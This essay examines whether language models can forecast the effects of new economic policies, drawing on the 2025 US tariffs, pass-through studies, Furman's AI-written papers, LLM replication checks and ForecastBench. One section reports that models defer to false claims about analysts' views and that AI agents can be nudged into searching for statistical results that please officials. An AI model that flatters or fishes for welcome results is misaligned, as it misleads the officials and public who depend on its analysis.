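Suppose a country changes its tariffs once a decade. 90% of shops expect each new tariff to last, so a 10% tariff raises import prices by 9%. An economist could find that result repeatedly in a century of data. Then a new government starts changing tariffs every few weeks. Only 30% of shops expect the latest one to last, and a 10% tariff now raises prices by 3%. The economist's estimate was accurate, but it depended on shops expecting tariffs to last. That expectation had never changed before, so the data couldn't show that the estimate depended on it.

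A language model can make the same mistake, because its training text describes people living under earlier policies. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on ordinary household behaviour, its forecasts of responses to policy improved but were still less accurate than assuming no effect.

But a model's training text also contains economic theory, including Lucas's own argument, and accounts of distant events such as the tariff of 1890. A model trained on such text might well predict that shops would hesitate. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) argues that simulated people played by language models can adapt as events unfold. In its simulated epidemic, people grew tired of restrictions and became less willing to isolate, which could make the outbreak worse.

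Theory and history help a model predict the direction of a response more than its size. For example, a model could not have learned from text written before 2025 whether 30% or 60% of American shops would expect that year's tariffs to last.

### More than fifty changes

President Trump announced the broadest of the tariffs on 2 April 2025, which he called Liberation Day. Before the end of the month he had cut them to 10% for every country except China (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, *Geoeconomic Pressure*, 2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that relied on emergency powers. That left the government with $166 billion to refund, according to Invezz's *One year on, did Trump's Liberation Day tariffs make America wealthier?* (2026).

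Froman (2026), in *Trump's New Tariffs*, describes how the administration immediately imposed a 10% tariff under a different law and began rebuilding the rest of its tariffs. In July it added duties on about 60 economies that it accused of failing to block imports made with forced labour. On 25 November it proposed further duties of 15% to 35% on China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries. According to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026), these would probably take effect in February or March 2027 at the earliest. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, cites a count of more than 50 changes to the tariff system since Trump returned to office.

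Even the average tariff depends on how economists measure it. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, put it at about 3% at the start of 2025 and about 16% at its peak that September. But Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated February 3, 2026)* (2026), which uses customs data, finds that it rose from 2.3% in January to 10.5% in November. Importers paid less than the official rates because some goods were exempt and because firms timed some shipments to avoid the tariffs and switched to suppliers in countries with lower rates. Amiti and colleagues find that importers paid about two-thirds of the official rate.

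In *The Slow Climb* (2026), Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler find that shops raised prices gradually over 2025, with Chinese goods 8.5% more expensive by December than a year earlier. Employ America, a research group, suggested that firms were waiting to see what the government would do next. That fits Lucas's argument, but firms had also stockpiled goods before the tariffs took effect, so they could keep selling at the old prices for a while.

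### What economists expected

In April 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, which estimates the effects of economic policies, expected the tariffs to lower that year's growth by 1.1 percentage points and raise unemployment by 0.57 points by the end of the year, according to Infometrics (2025). The IMF cut its growth forecast by 0.9 points, to 1.8%. FXStreet (2025) published a forecast that the economy would start shrinking in the third quarter.

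We can check forecasts from three surveys of economists against later figures: the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), its Livingston Survey, published as *Forecasters Project Lower Rates of Real GDP Growth and Rising Unemployment Rate* (2025), and a Bloomberg survey reported by Treasury & Risk (2025).

| Survey | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, second quarter of 2025 | 37% chance that GDP would shrink that quarter | GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.3% |
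| Livingston, June 2025 | Growth at an annual rate of 0.5% in the first half of 2025 | About 1.4% |
| Bloomberg, August 2025 | Core inflation peaking at 3.2% in the fourth quarter | About 3.1% in January 2026, then 3.3% in July |

One quarter can't show that a 37% chance was wrong. The 3.3% growth figure was also misleading, because firms had rushed to import goods early in the year and then imported fewer, which distorted the figures for both quarters (Fox Business, *US economy grew at a faster pace in Q2*). The half-year average is more informative, and economists' forecast for it was 0.9 points too low, even though they made it in June, when the half-year was nearly over.

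They did better on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Their forecast for the end of 2025 was close, but they expected inflation to ease after that, and by July 2026 it was higher.

The Budget Lab's 1.1-point figure can't be checked in this way because it estimates the effect of a policy. The economy grew, but an AI investment boom was supporting it, and growth might have been faster without the tariffs. *Effective U.S. tariff rate hits 17.9% and What It Means for Distributors*, from Distribution Strategy, reports that by October 2025 the Budget Lab had lowered its estimate to 0.5 points for each of 2025 and 2026. At that point, the Budget Lab expected consumer prices to rise by 1.3%. In April 2026 it estimated that the 2025 tariffs had raised them by 0.5% to 1%, according to Pinner (2026), in *US Tariffs Hiked Consumer Prices By 0.5% To 1%, Report Says*.

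A rough calculation, which mixes two organisations' measures, suggests why the price estimate was too high. The Budget Lab's 1.3% estimate was based on an average tariff of 17.9%, about 15.6 points above the January level, so each point added about 0.083% to prices. By November, the rate importers actually paid had risen by only 8.2 points, which would raise prices by about 0.7%, within the later range. The Budget Lab may therefore have been right about how prices respond to tariffs, and its main error may have been overestimating how much tariff importers would pay.

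### How much did tariffs raise prices?

Amiti and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the tariffs was passed on to import prices at the border, and foreign suppliers absorbed the rest. A 10% tariff on all imports raised the price of consumer goods by only about 2.6% over twelve months, because many of those goods are made in the United States and about half of a typical retail price pays for transport, wholesaling and retailing.

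Of the 2.6%, 1.7 points came from imported goods, whose prices rose quickly. The other 0.9 points came from American goods, because their makers paid more for imported parts and faced less competition from abroad. These increases took nine to twelve months to reach consumers. A forecaster who looked at shop prices in the summer of 2025 could easily have concluded that the tariffs were nearly harmless.

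Economists at the Federal Reserve disagree about what the 2025 tariffs did to inflation. In *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time* (2026), Somale and two colleagues estimate that tariffs had raised the price of goods other than food and energy by 3.1% as of February 2026. Reason's *Federal Reserve* (2026) quotes their conclusion that this increase explained all of the excess inflation in those goods. The increase added 0.8 percentage points to core inflation.

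In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) estimate only 0.2 to 0.4 points for July. They calculated how much the price of each type of good would have risen if firms had passed on the whole tariff, then compared this with how far its inflation exceeded the 2015–2019 average. In December 2025 the two were hardly related. By July 2026 heavily taxed goods had clearly become more expensive. Clothing inflation, for example, had risen from 0.3% to 3.5%.

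Mehrotra and Waugh left out video and computing equipment, which has faced few tariffs. Its prices used to fall by 6.5% a year but rose by 12.2% in the year to July, as the AI boom increased demand for memory chips and other hardware. That added another 0.4 percentage points to core inflation. Blaming tariffs for all the unusual inflation in goods would roughly double the estimate of their effect.

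The different dates may explain part of the gap between 0.8 and 0.2–0.4. But the Dallas Fed estimates that the effect peaked in February, while Mehrotra and Waugh find that it became more visible after February. These studies also compare heavily taxed goods with lightly taxed ones, so they leave out any effect on all prices at once (the missing intercept problem).

### Twenty-one tariff changes in 180 years

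Forecasters have few precedents to learn from. den Besten and colleagues had only 21 usable tariff changes, and most of those since the Second World War were small. A one-point rise in the average tariff cut imports by around 4% almost immediately and reduced output by up to 0.9%.

If those numbers held for the 8.2-point rise in 2025, imports would fall by about a third and output would eventually fall by 7%, which would be a severe depression. In fact, Americans imported slightly more in 2025 than in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2026). Stockpiling explains some of this, and the worst effect on output may take years to arrive, since den Besten and colleagues find that output stays below its earlier trend for at least eight years. But it seems more likely that effects estimated from small changes can't simply be multiplied by eight.

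The price effects also differ between periods. Equitable Growth's *New research examines the historical macroeconomic effects of tariffs* describes an explanation from an earlier version of the study. Under the gold standard, a tariff reduced imports, so less gold left the country, the money supply grew, and prices rose. Under a floating exchange rate, a tariff strengthens the dollar instead, which holds prices down. A pattern learned from the 1890s would therefore mislead someone forecasting in the 1990s, for much the reason Lucas gave.

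The earlier version found no significant effect on prices after the war, whereas the newer one finds that prices fell. Neither finding would have helped a model trained on both versions predict the higher goods prices of 2025 and 2026.

### Did any model forecast the tariffs' effects?

No published test appears to have recorded and then scored a language model's forecast of how the 2025 tariffs would affect prices, output or jobs. ChatMacro, a live test of inflation forecasting, was running when Trump announced them, but its stale forecasts came from a model that had no internet access and couldn't have known about the tariffs.

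When a journalist asked ChatGPT about the tariffs for GOBankingRates' *I Asked ChatGPT How the Trump Tariffs Will Affect the Economy*, it replied that higher costs and weaker demand were undermining the goal of reviving factory jobs. This had already been reported, so there is no forecast to score. ChatGPT also mentioned the fall in share prices in April 2025 but not the recovery to record highs.

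Researchers have tested whether models can predict the tariffs themselves, which is useful to an importer but not to a finance ministry that already knows what it is planning. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) includes a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. The model correctly answered no on both attempts, with 88% and 58% confidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model had to name the country that would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. It incorrectly chose South Korea, with 85% confidence. Further training made it less confident but no more accurate on this question.

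Researchers could still run a clean backtest with GPT-5.1, whose knowledge cutoff is September 2024, by describing the tariffs to it and asking for their effects without giving it web access. But its score would depend on which estimate of the actual effects they used. A forecast that tariffs would add 0.3 points to core inflation would match Mehrotra and Waugh's estimate but differ from Somale's by half a point.

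### The inflation surge of 2021–22

The inflation that followed the pandemic is another shock with little recent precedent. Partly because of disrupted supply chains, US inflation peaked at 9.9% in the second quarter of 2022, on the quarterly measure used in Oklahoma State University's *Economic Outlook 2025 Summer* (2025). In Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici's comparison, which covers the surge, professional forecasters' year-ahead predictions typically missed by almost 4 percentage points.

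In an early test in 2023, Van Pham and Scott Cunningham asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict events in 2022, including monthly inflation and unemployment. The training data of the versions they used ended in September 2021. GPT-4 predicted more accurately when asked to write a story set in the future, such as one in which Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell looks back on the year, than when asked for a prediction directly. When Pham and Cunningham later repeated the questions on versions with newer training data, accuracy rose sharply, which suggests that the original answers were forecasts and not outcomes the models had seen in training.

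This result is now mainly of historical interest, and it was never strong evidence about unprecedented shocks. Inflation was already above 5% by September 2021, so GPT-4's training data covered the start of the surge. A year of monthly figures is also only one episode, and when several prompts are tried, one may do well by luck.

### Reading thousands of company reports

Models have been more useful for measuring how firms respond to tariffs. Clayton and colleagues used open-weight models to read analysts' reports and hundreds of thousands of transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. For each document, the models recorded whether tariffs had affected the firm, which countries imposed them and how the firm responded.

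Under the instructions, the model counts a company's action as a response to tariffs only if the company attributes the action to them. For example, it counts the expansion of an American factory if the company says tariffs are the reason, but not if the company mentions tariffs and then says it is expanding because demand is strong. Clayton and colleagues call the result a "subjective causal effect" because it depends on the company's own account of why it acted.

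In April 2025, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues found that a record share of firms reported harm from the threat of tariffs, and that more American firms than foreign ones planned to raise prices. In the 2026 version, they report that about half of the losses firms attributed to tariffs came from duties on imports, and another 14% from tariffs on exports, including retaliation. Firms that gained relied little on foreign inputs but raised their prices anyway. This supports Amiti and colleagues' finding that American producers charge more when tariffs make foreign rivals' goods more expensive.

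Lookahead bias is a smaller problem here because the answer is in the document the model reads. Clayton and colleagues also found that different models largely agreed with one another and with human readers. Analysts' reports gave similar results to earnings calls, which matters because executives might blame tariffs for their own mistakes.

An economist could use these reports to improve a forecast well before official statistics come out. But the reports mainly cover large listed companies, and counting how many firms plan to raise prices doesn't show how much consumer prices will rise.

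### The formula that chatbots suggested

Soon after the Liberation Day announcement, people noticed that the White House's tariff rates followed a simple rule. Each country's rate was the US trade deficit with that country divided by US imports from it, then halved, with a minimum of 10%. If the United States buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the deficit is $60 billion, or 60% of imports, so the tariff is 30%.

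According to Fortune (2025), *The Verge* found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of the tariff formula when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits and level the playing field. Some commentators concluded that the White House had used AI.

The resemblance doesn't show that. The question already said that the answer should be easy and based on trade deficits, and one widely shared version also set the 10% minimum. There aren't many simple rules that fit. Four chatbots agreeing is also less impressive than four economists agreeing, since the chatbots learned from much of the same text. Gizmodo makes a similar point and notes that the White House published a more complicated formula:

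Tariff before halving = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports fall when their prices rise, and φ is the share of the tariff that ends up in import prices. The White House set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they cancel out, leaving the simple rule.

Economists at the AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that the value of φ was a mistake that made the calculated tariffs about four times too high. Amiti and colleagues' later estimates support their argument. About 90% of a tariff reaches import prices, which the formula should use, while only about a quarter reaches the price of consumer goods. With φ at 0.9, the country in the example would face a tariff of 16.7% before halving and 8.3% after, so the 10% minimum would apply.

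The episode shows that a model may give a usable answer to a badly chosen question. Both the formula and the user's question treat any trade deficit as a sign of unfair treatment. According to Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, ChatGPT's answer to one user did include a warning that its rule left out retaliation, supply chains and how trade responds to prices.

The official formula also implies a forecast, because the administration described the formula's rates, before it halved them, as the tariffs that would eliminate the US trade deficit with each country. The overall US trade deficit grew by 2% in 2025, according to Invezz, but that isn't a fair test of the formula because the government used halved rates from the start and then kept changing them.

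## Can governments rely on models for economic advice today?

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama. In October 2026 he said that if he were running the council again and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*, Axios). Many of his former colleagues objected. They argued mostly about how much of an adviser's work models can do, and said little about whether models can forecast the effects of a new policy.

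### What Furman built

Furman had just launched Econvitals, a website that tracks the US economy. He built it in his spare time with a few research assistants and a lot of help from Claude, and used OpenAI's Codex to cross-check the work. The site summarises new data and research, and scores how strongly each Federal Reserve official favours higher or lower interest rates.

He had also built Paperwright, which writes whole economics papers. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) describes how it works. Someone types in a topic, and Claude chooses a question, reads the literature, gathers data and writes a time-stamped plan before it sees any results. After the analysis, simulated referees review the draft, and the system checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. In an example from the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*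 (Furman, 2026), Furman asked in one sentence how a rise in Britain's minimum wage had affected jobs, incomes and poverty, and had a 90-page paper three hours later.

One of the five papers Furman has posted examines whether data centres raise electricity prices. It covers 182 US counties and finds no detectable change in household prices in the six years after a county's first data centre opened. But its more cautious estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 4.5%, so it isn't proof that prices don't rise. Furman's request for this paper was also much longer than a sentence. He named the data files, suggested using permits for backup generators to date the openings, and listed the statistical methods, so some of the paper's competence is his. He warns that nobody has verified the five papers and that they may contain mistakes.

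In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers' staff of 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI, with guidance from senior economists, could do 95% of the job he had there as a junior economist under President Clinton, when he tracked data, wrote memos and worked on the administration's forecast. But he says AI could not do the chair's job, which is mostly briefing the president, testifying to Congress and arguing in meetings. He also finds models less creative than the best people, and says the remaining staff would need to talk constantly with other economists to get new ideas and have their own challenged.

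### What his critics said

*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) includes comments from Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden. He wrote that White House officials want not only a standard analysis of the latest jobs report but also to know how it fits the president's agenda, or even that day's trip to Iowa. He thinks this takes an ability to judge the people and the situation that AI lacks and probably always will.

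Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who also worked at the CEA, asked where senior economists would come from if governments stopped hiring junior ones. Members of Furman's staff went on to found the Budget Lab at Yale and to run economic policy at the Treasury. "No model does that," Sahm wrote. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, likes that a senior person with an idea no longer has to depend on anyone. But she worries that if young experts stop replacing old ones, AI will supply the ideas as well.

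Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US health department and a member of the Council of Economic Advisers in President Trump's first term, built AI tools at two federal offices. He found that the tools made economic research better and faster, which increased demand for it, so the offices needed more economists. Neale Mahoney of Stanford said senior economists should build organisations in which people and AI complement each other.

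Sahm later raised a different objection in a Bloomberg column, which the Chinese news site Phoenix describes in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (凤凰网, 2026). She argued that the CEA's most important job is to stop bad ideas, which people point out but AI models tend not to. Her example is the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a CEA staffer in the 1960s wrote a memo against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. Many staff economists are on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they risk less by saying no than political appointees do.

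She also said the president had asked why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans said they couldn't find $400 for an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff searched every dataset they could and wrote several memos. She argued that AI would have sped up the work but couldn't have given a better answer, because nobody had one.

The worries about training and about gauging people's reactions would remain even if models' analysis were perfect. But researchers can test Sahm's claim that models don't flag bad ideas.

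### Checking 4,452 published papers

There is good evidence that models can handle existing economic research. Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package, which contains the data and code behind a paper. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 of these packages from five leading journals. For each one, the model:

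1. reran the calculations and compared the results with the published ones
2. tested how sensitive the findings were to small changes in the data
3. looked for faster or more accurate ways to do the calculations
4. looked for useful additions that fitted the paper's aims and assumptions.

The model flagged discrepancies in 78% of the papers or their appendices (3,460 papers). In 496 papers, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with no loss of accuracy. It also developed an extension for 923 papers. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which has not endorsed the results.

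The 78% figure doesn't measure how serious the discrepancies are, and some may be the model's own mistakes. Of 1,908 papers that Schwartz and colleagues tested for sensitivity, 963 had an estimate that changed by more than 100% when the model removed a single unit of data. But when an estimate is close to zero, even a tiny change can exceed 100%. For example, a change from 0.01 to −0.01 is a change of 200%.

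*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reports similar success on 92 studies that used instrumental variables, a method that estimates effects from changes caused by something outside the study. An AI workflow reproduced 87% of them from start to finish and failed on the rest because their published materials were incomplete. But people can still be better at this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment with earlier models on checking social science findings. Researchers with an AI assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than researchers working without AI.

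Writing a new paper is harder than checking an existing one. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, Cowen (2026) quotes a report by *The Economist* on 1,000 papers written by AI agents. An AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of them, and some invalidated the main result. In a separate check of 100 papers that top journals had accepted, one in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, and the journal papers had already passed peer review, so the gap between AI and human authors may be smaller than it looks.

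Furman told Axios that the output is "completely reliable" with fact-checking agents, but he was talking about facts, and a paper with correct facts can still compare the wrong groups. Axios also describes how AI rebuilt 48 social science papers from raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the originals, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, and better models were at fault less often.

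### Last year's minimum wage and next year's

Paperwright could study Britain's minimum wage increase because it had already happened and data on jobs and pay existed. No such data exist for an increase a minister is still considering. The earlier increase is still useful evidence, but someone has to judge whether employers will respond the same way to the next one, especially if it is larger or comes in a recession.

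The same gap exists for tariffs. A model could rerun Amiti and colleagues' calculations for the 2025 tariffs, but the results wouldn't show whether shops will expect next year's tariff to last or how the central bank will respond.

Furman lists work on the administration's forecast among the tasks AI could do, but neither he nor his critics offer a record of how accurate such forecasts are. The strongest results so far are Vivalt's, which are for experiments rather than national policies. A government could reasonably have a model collect earlier estimates, check the code behind them and work out what each would imply for a new policy. But there isn't yet evidence to justify relying on the model's own estimate of the new policy's effect.

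### What central banks use models for

Most published examples of official use come from central banks, and most involve using a model to read documents or help with calculations. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026) notes growing interest in using AI for a wide range of the banks' work.

Bank of England staff visit companies and write reports on what they hear. In *Artificial intelligence meets business intelligence*, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Rawat (2026) had a language model read these reports and score how much materials, wages or demand drove each firm's price changes. The latest reports suggest that costs rose markedly after conflict in the Middle East, but so far the rise has been narrower and less persistent than in 2022.

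*Narratives under the microscope* (Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov, 2026) applied language models to transcripts of the Bank of England's interest-rate meetings from 2015 to 2017. Members' views on both growth and inflation predicted votes to raise rates, but only their views on growth explained votes to cut. *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally*, by Vilán (2026) at the Federal Reserve, combines language models with economic models to assess monetary policy around the world.

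The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has gone further towards doing the calculations. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) gives an AI coding agent a set of instructions, verified specifications of standard economic models and tested reference material. The agent doesn't have to invent an economic model each time, which should make its work easier to check.

Finance ministries could give models similar work. For example, Afonso and Galiani used an AI workflow to update a database of tax breaks in eight Latin American and Caribbean countries, for about the cost of a few hours of a research assistant's time. The workflow covered all 22 descriptive fields but left documented gaps in the figures a ministry would need to estimate lost revenue.

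Some central banks also forecast with AI, though not necessarily with language models. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that a machine-learning system's forecasts of quarterly GDP growth at the Czech National Bank were off by 0.22 percentage points on average, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. None of these institutions describes a language model recommending a policy or forecasting the effect of a proposed one.

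### The candidate in the prompt

A minister's question often mentions a party, a politician or a slogan, and any of these might change a model's forecast. Max Ghenis, who runs the policy-simulation nonprofit PolicyEngine, examined this in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*. He asked models to write a scene set in January 2026 in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the data for 2025, and he varied whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump had won the 2024 US election. He repeated this 500 times for each model and statistic.

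The table shows how much better the models expected 2025 to be under Harris.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (2017 dollars) | $388 higher | $802 higher |
| Poverty rate | 1.76 points lower | 3.42 points lower |
| Fine-particle pollution (µg/m³) | 1.26 lower | 1.51 lower |

The smaller GPT-4o-mini also favoured Harris, while Claude and Gemini declined to answer. If GDP per person is around $68,500, as in the prompt's sample answer, Grok's gap is about 1.2%, which is a lot for one year of a presidency.

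But the gap doesn't prove political bias, because the candidates had different policies and nobody can observe 2025 under Harris. The forecasts are also conditional on who won, so they have the same problem as the invented tariff economy. The prompt gave GDP only up to 2023, and voters tend to reward the governing party when the economy is strong, so a Harris victory would be a sign of a stronger economy in 2024. A model that accounted for this correctly could predict higher GDP under Harris even if both candidates' policies had the same effects.

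Lee, Yun and colleagues' newer test avoids some of this by using questions with published answers. Most models did better when the evidence favoured government intervention, but the gap was tiny for trade. Slant is therefore probably a bigger worry in advice on healthcare than in advice on tariffs.

A government can test whether party labels affect a model's forecasts by describing the same tariff as a Republican proposal, as a Democratic proposal, and with no party named. A difference between the forecasts could occasionally be justified, for instance if one party is more likely to keep the tariff, so the question should say how long the tariff will last. The government can then remove the party names and report the range of forecasts from several neutral wordings.

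Human advisers have political views too, and US presidents choose chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers partly because they share the president's views. Wording also affects people. In one experiment, participants preferred whichever safety budget they were told was the current one. A minister usually knows an adviser's politics and so can more easily allow for them. But slant is easier to measure in a model, because nobody can ask a human adviser the same question 500 times, varying the party named.

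### Would a model tell the minister no?

The best evidence for Sahm's worry about bad ideas is He's test, in which models became much less accurate when given a false claim about what analysts believed. Other researchers found that subtle prompts can push AI coding agents to look for statistical choices that confirm a hoped-for result. But models don't always comply. One of Paperwright's papers, for example, reports in full that its planned main test didn't work.

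An agent that looks for a welcome result will often find one. Suppose a policy has no effect and an agent tests it in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the minister sees only the one successful test out of 20, the policy appears to work. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, warns that AI agents make this kind of search fast and cheap. It recommends logging everything an agent tries, then testing the winning method on data the agent has not used. The log would show the other 19 tests, and a false result would have only a 5% chance of passing the final test. The paper's agents searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts and found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks.

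That remedy needs data, so it doesn't work for forecasts about new policies. When officials ask a model for one of these forecasts, they can leave out the minister's preference and separately ask for the strongest case against the policy.

Economists also search for results that suit them or their employers, and did so long before AI, but an impressive study used to take months to produce. Scott Wallsten, the podcast's host, asked Furman how policymakers will decide which studies to believe when every side can produce them overnight. For now, a staff economist on loan from a university has a reputation to protect and a job to go back to, which make it easier to refuse when officials want a particular result.

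### When every ministry asks the same model

Asking several models seems like a good way to catch mistakes, but it helps much less if they make the same ones. If each model's forecast has an error variance of σ², the error variance of the average of N models is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. With ten models and uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0), averaging cuts the variance to a tenth of a single model's. With ρ = 0.8, averaging only cuts it to 82%, about the same reduction as from 1.2 independent models.

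Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of policy effects. But four chatbots suggested much the same tariff formula, and three leading models all greatly overestimated how much of a permanent pay rise households said they would spend. If many central banks relied on similar models that underestimated inflation, they might keep interest rates too low at the same time. An update by one developer could also change, on the same day, the advice many governments receive.

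Human economists also make shared errors. Most expected minimum wages to reduce employment before Card and Krueger's study, and professional forecasters as a group badly underestimated the inflation surge of 2021–22. But governments hire different people, who use different data and argue with one another in public.

Governments would gain more from combining different forecasting methods than from consulting more chatbots. At the Czech central bank, for example, a machine-learning system and the bank's economists produce about equally accurate forecasts. If the two tend to be wrong at different times, the average of their forecasts will be more accurate than either. A ministry could check this by recording every forecast and seeing which methods are wrong at the same time.

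### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can also be accurate because it caused the outcome. Imagine that people expect growth of 2% and will cut their spending if an official forecast is lower:

Growth = 1.5% − 0.5 × (2% − forecast)

Suppose growth would be 1.5% with no forecast. If the government publishes a forecast of 1.5%, people cut back and growth falls to 1.25%. If it publishes 1%, growth falls to 1%. The second forecast is perfectly accurate, but it leaves growth half a point lower than no forecast would.

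Gorodnichenko and Heil's experiment suggests that conversations with an AI assistant can affect spending too, but it didn't test whether they can affect a whole economy. That probably depends on how many people ask for advice and whether they get similar answers.

One remedy, proposed for Covid-19 forecasts, is to make a separate forecast for each likely response. A government can also ask for a forecast privately and decide later whether to publish it. Central banks have long dealt with this problem in their own forecasts, and sometimes use announcements to change what people expect. But they know what they have announced and when, whereas they can't see what AI assistants tell millions of households in private.

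## What benchmarks would show that a model's policy advice can be trusted?

A minister choosing between a model and a human adviser would want to compare their track records. ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, already provides a public record of how AI systems and people perform at forecasting world events in general. It includes only questions about the future, so no model can have read the answers in training (Karger, Chen et al., *ForecastBench*, 2024).

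### How ForecastBench works

Researchers release a new set of questions every two weeks. By October 2025, each set had 500 yes-or-no questions, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. One was whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of expected inflation over 30 years would rise within a year. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

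The score for each forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For market questions that haven't resolved, the researchers use the crowd's latest estimate as the outcome. They average the two halves with equal weight and adjust for difficulty, because forecasters who join at different times answer different questions.

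The leaderboard now shows a "Brier Index", which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so a Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%. The index can reward forecasters for exaggerating. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index and said that forecasters would still do best by giving their honest probabilities, but Kučinskas and colleagues corrected this in March 2026. Suppose there is one question, and the event has a 70% chance. An honest forecast of 70% gets an average index of 58%, while a forecast of 100% gets 70%. With hundreds of questions the reward for exaggerating nearly disappears, but a test of national policies would have far fewer.

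### Parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, a group of 39 scored 0.096 on ForecastBench. Members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between the top AI systems and superforecasters had become too small to distinguish from chance. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The p-value for the difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' was 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked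 above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

The Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects to this method in *Not So Fast* and adds that the superforecasters worked "largely alone". The second complaint is overstated, because Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine-day exercise.

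A contest with new human forecasts gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

A more serious problem is that some models copy the market's forecast. ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets models see that forecast, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The copier line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculated that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market forecast they were given. Copying a good market forecast is sensible, but most policy proposals have no market to copy from.

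### How much of it is economics?

In the 2024 question bank, 899 of 6,402 questions (14%) were about economics and business. Of these, 509 came from Yahoo Finance and 166 from FRED, a database of economic statistics. The researchers drew each question set equally from nine sources, and these two were entirely economic. Economic questions therefore probably made up at least a fifth of a typical set, though many of them were about share prices.

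Even the economic questions don't test whether a model can predict a policy's effect, because a model can correctly forecast that inflation will rise without estimating how much any policy contributed.

The original version came closer, because half of its questions asked for the chances of two events together. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a tariff starts and inflation exceeds 3%, and a 10% chance that the tariff starts and inflation doesn't. Its conditional forecast is a 67% chance of inflation above 3% if the tariff starts. But conditional forecasts got the sign of the tariff's effect wrong in the earlier example of the strong and weak economy. The 2024 models also weren't good at these questions. Adding them to the ordinary ones widened the superforecasters' lead over the best model from 0.026 to 0.054, even though the researchers calculated the superforecasters' answers by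 assuming that the two events were unrelated.

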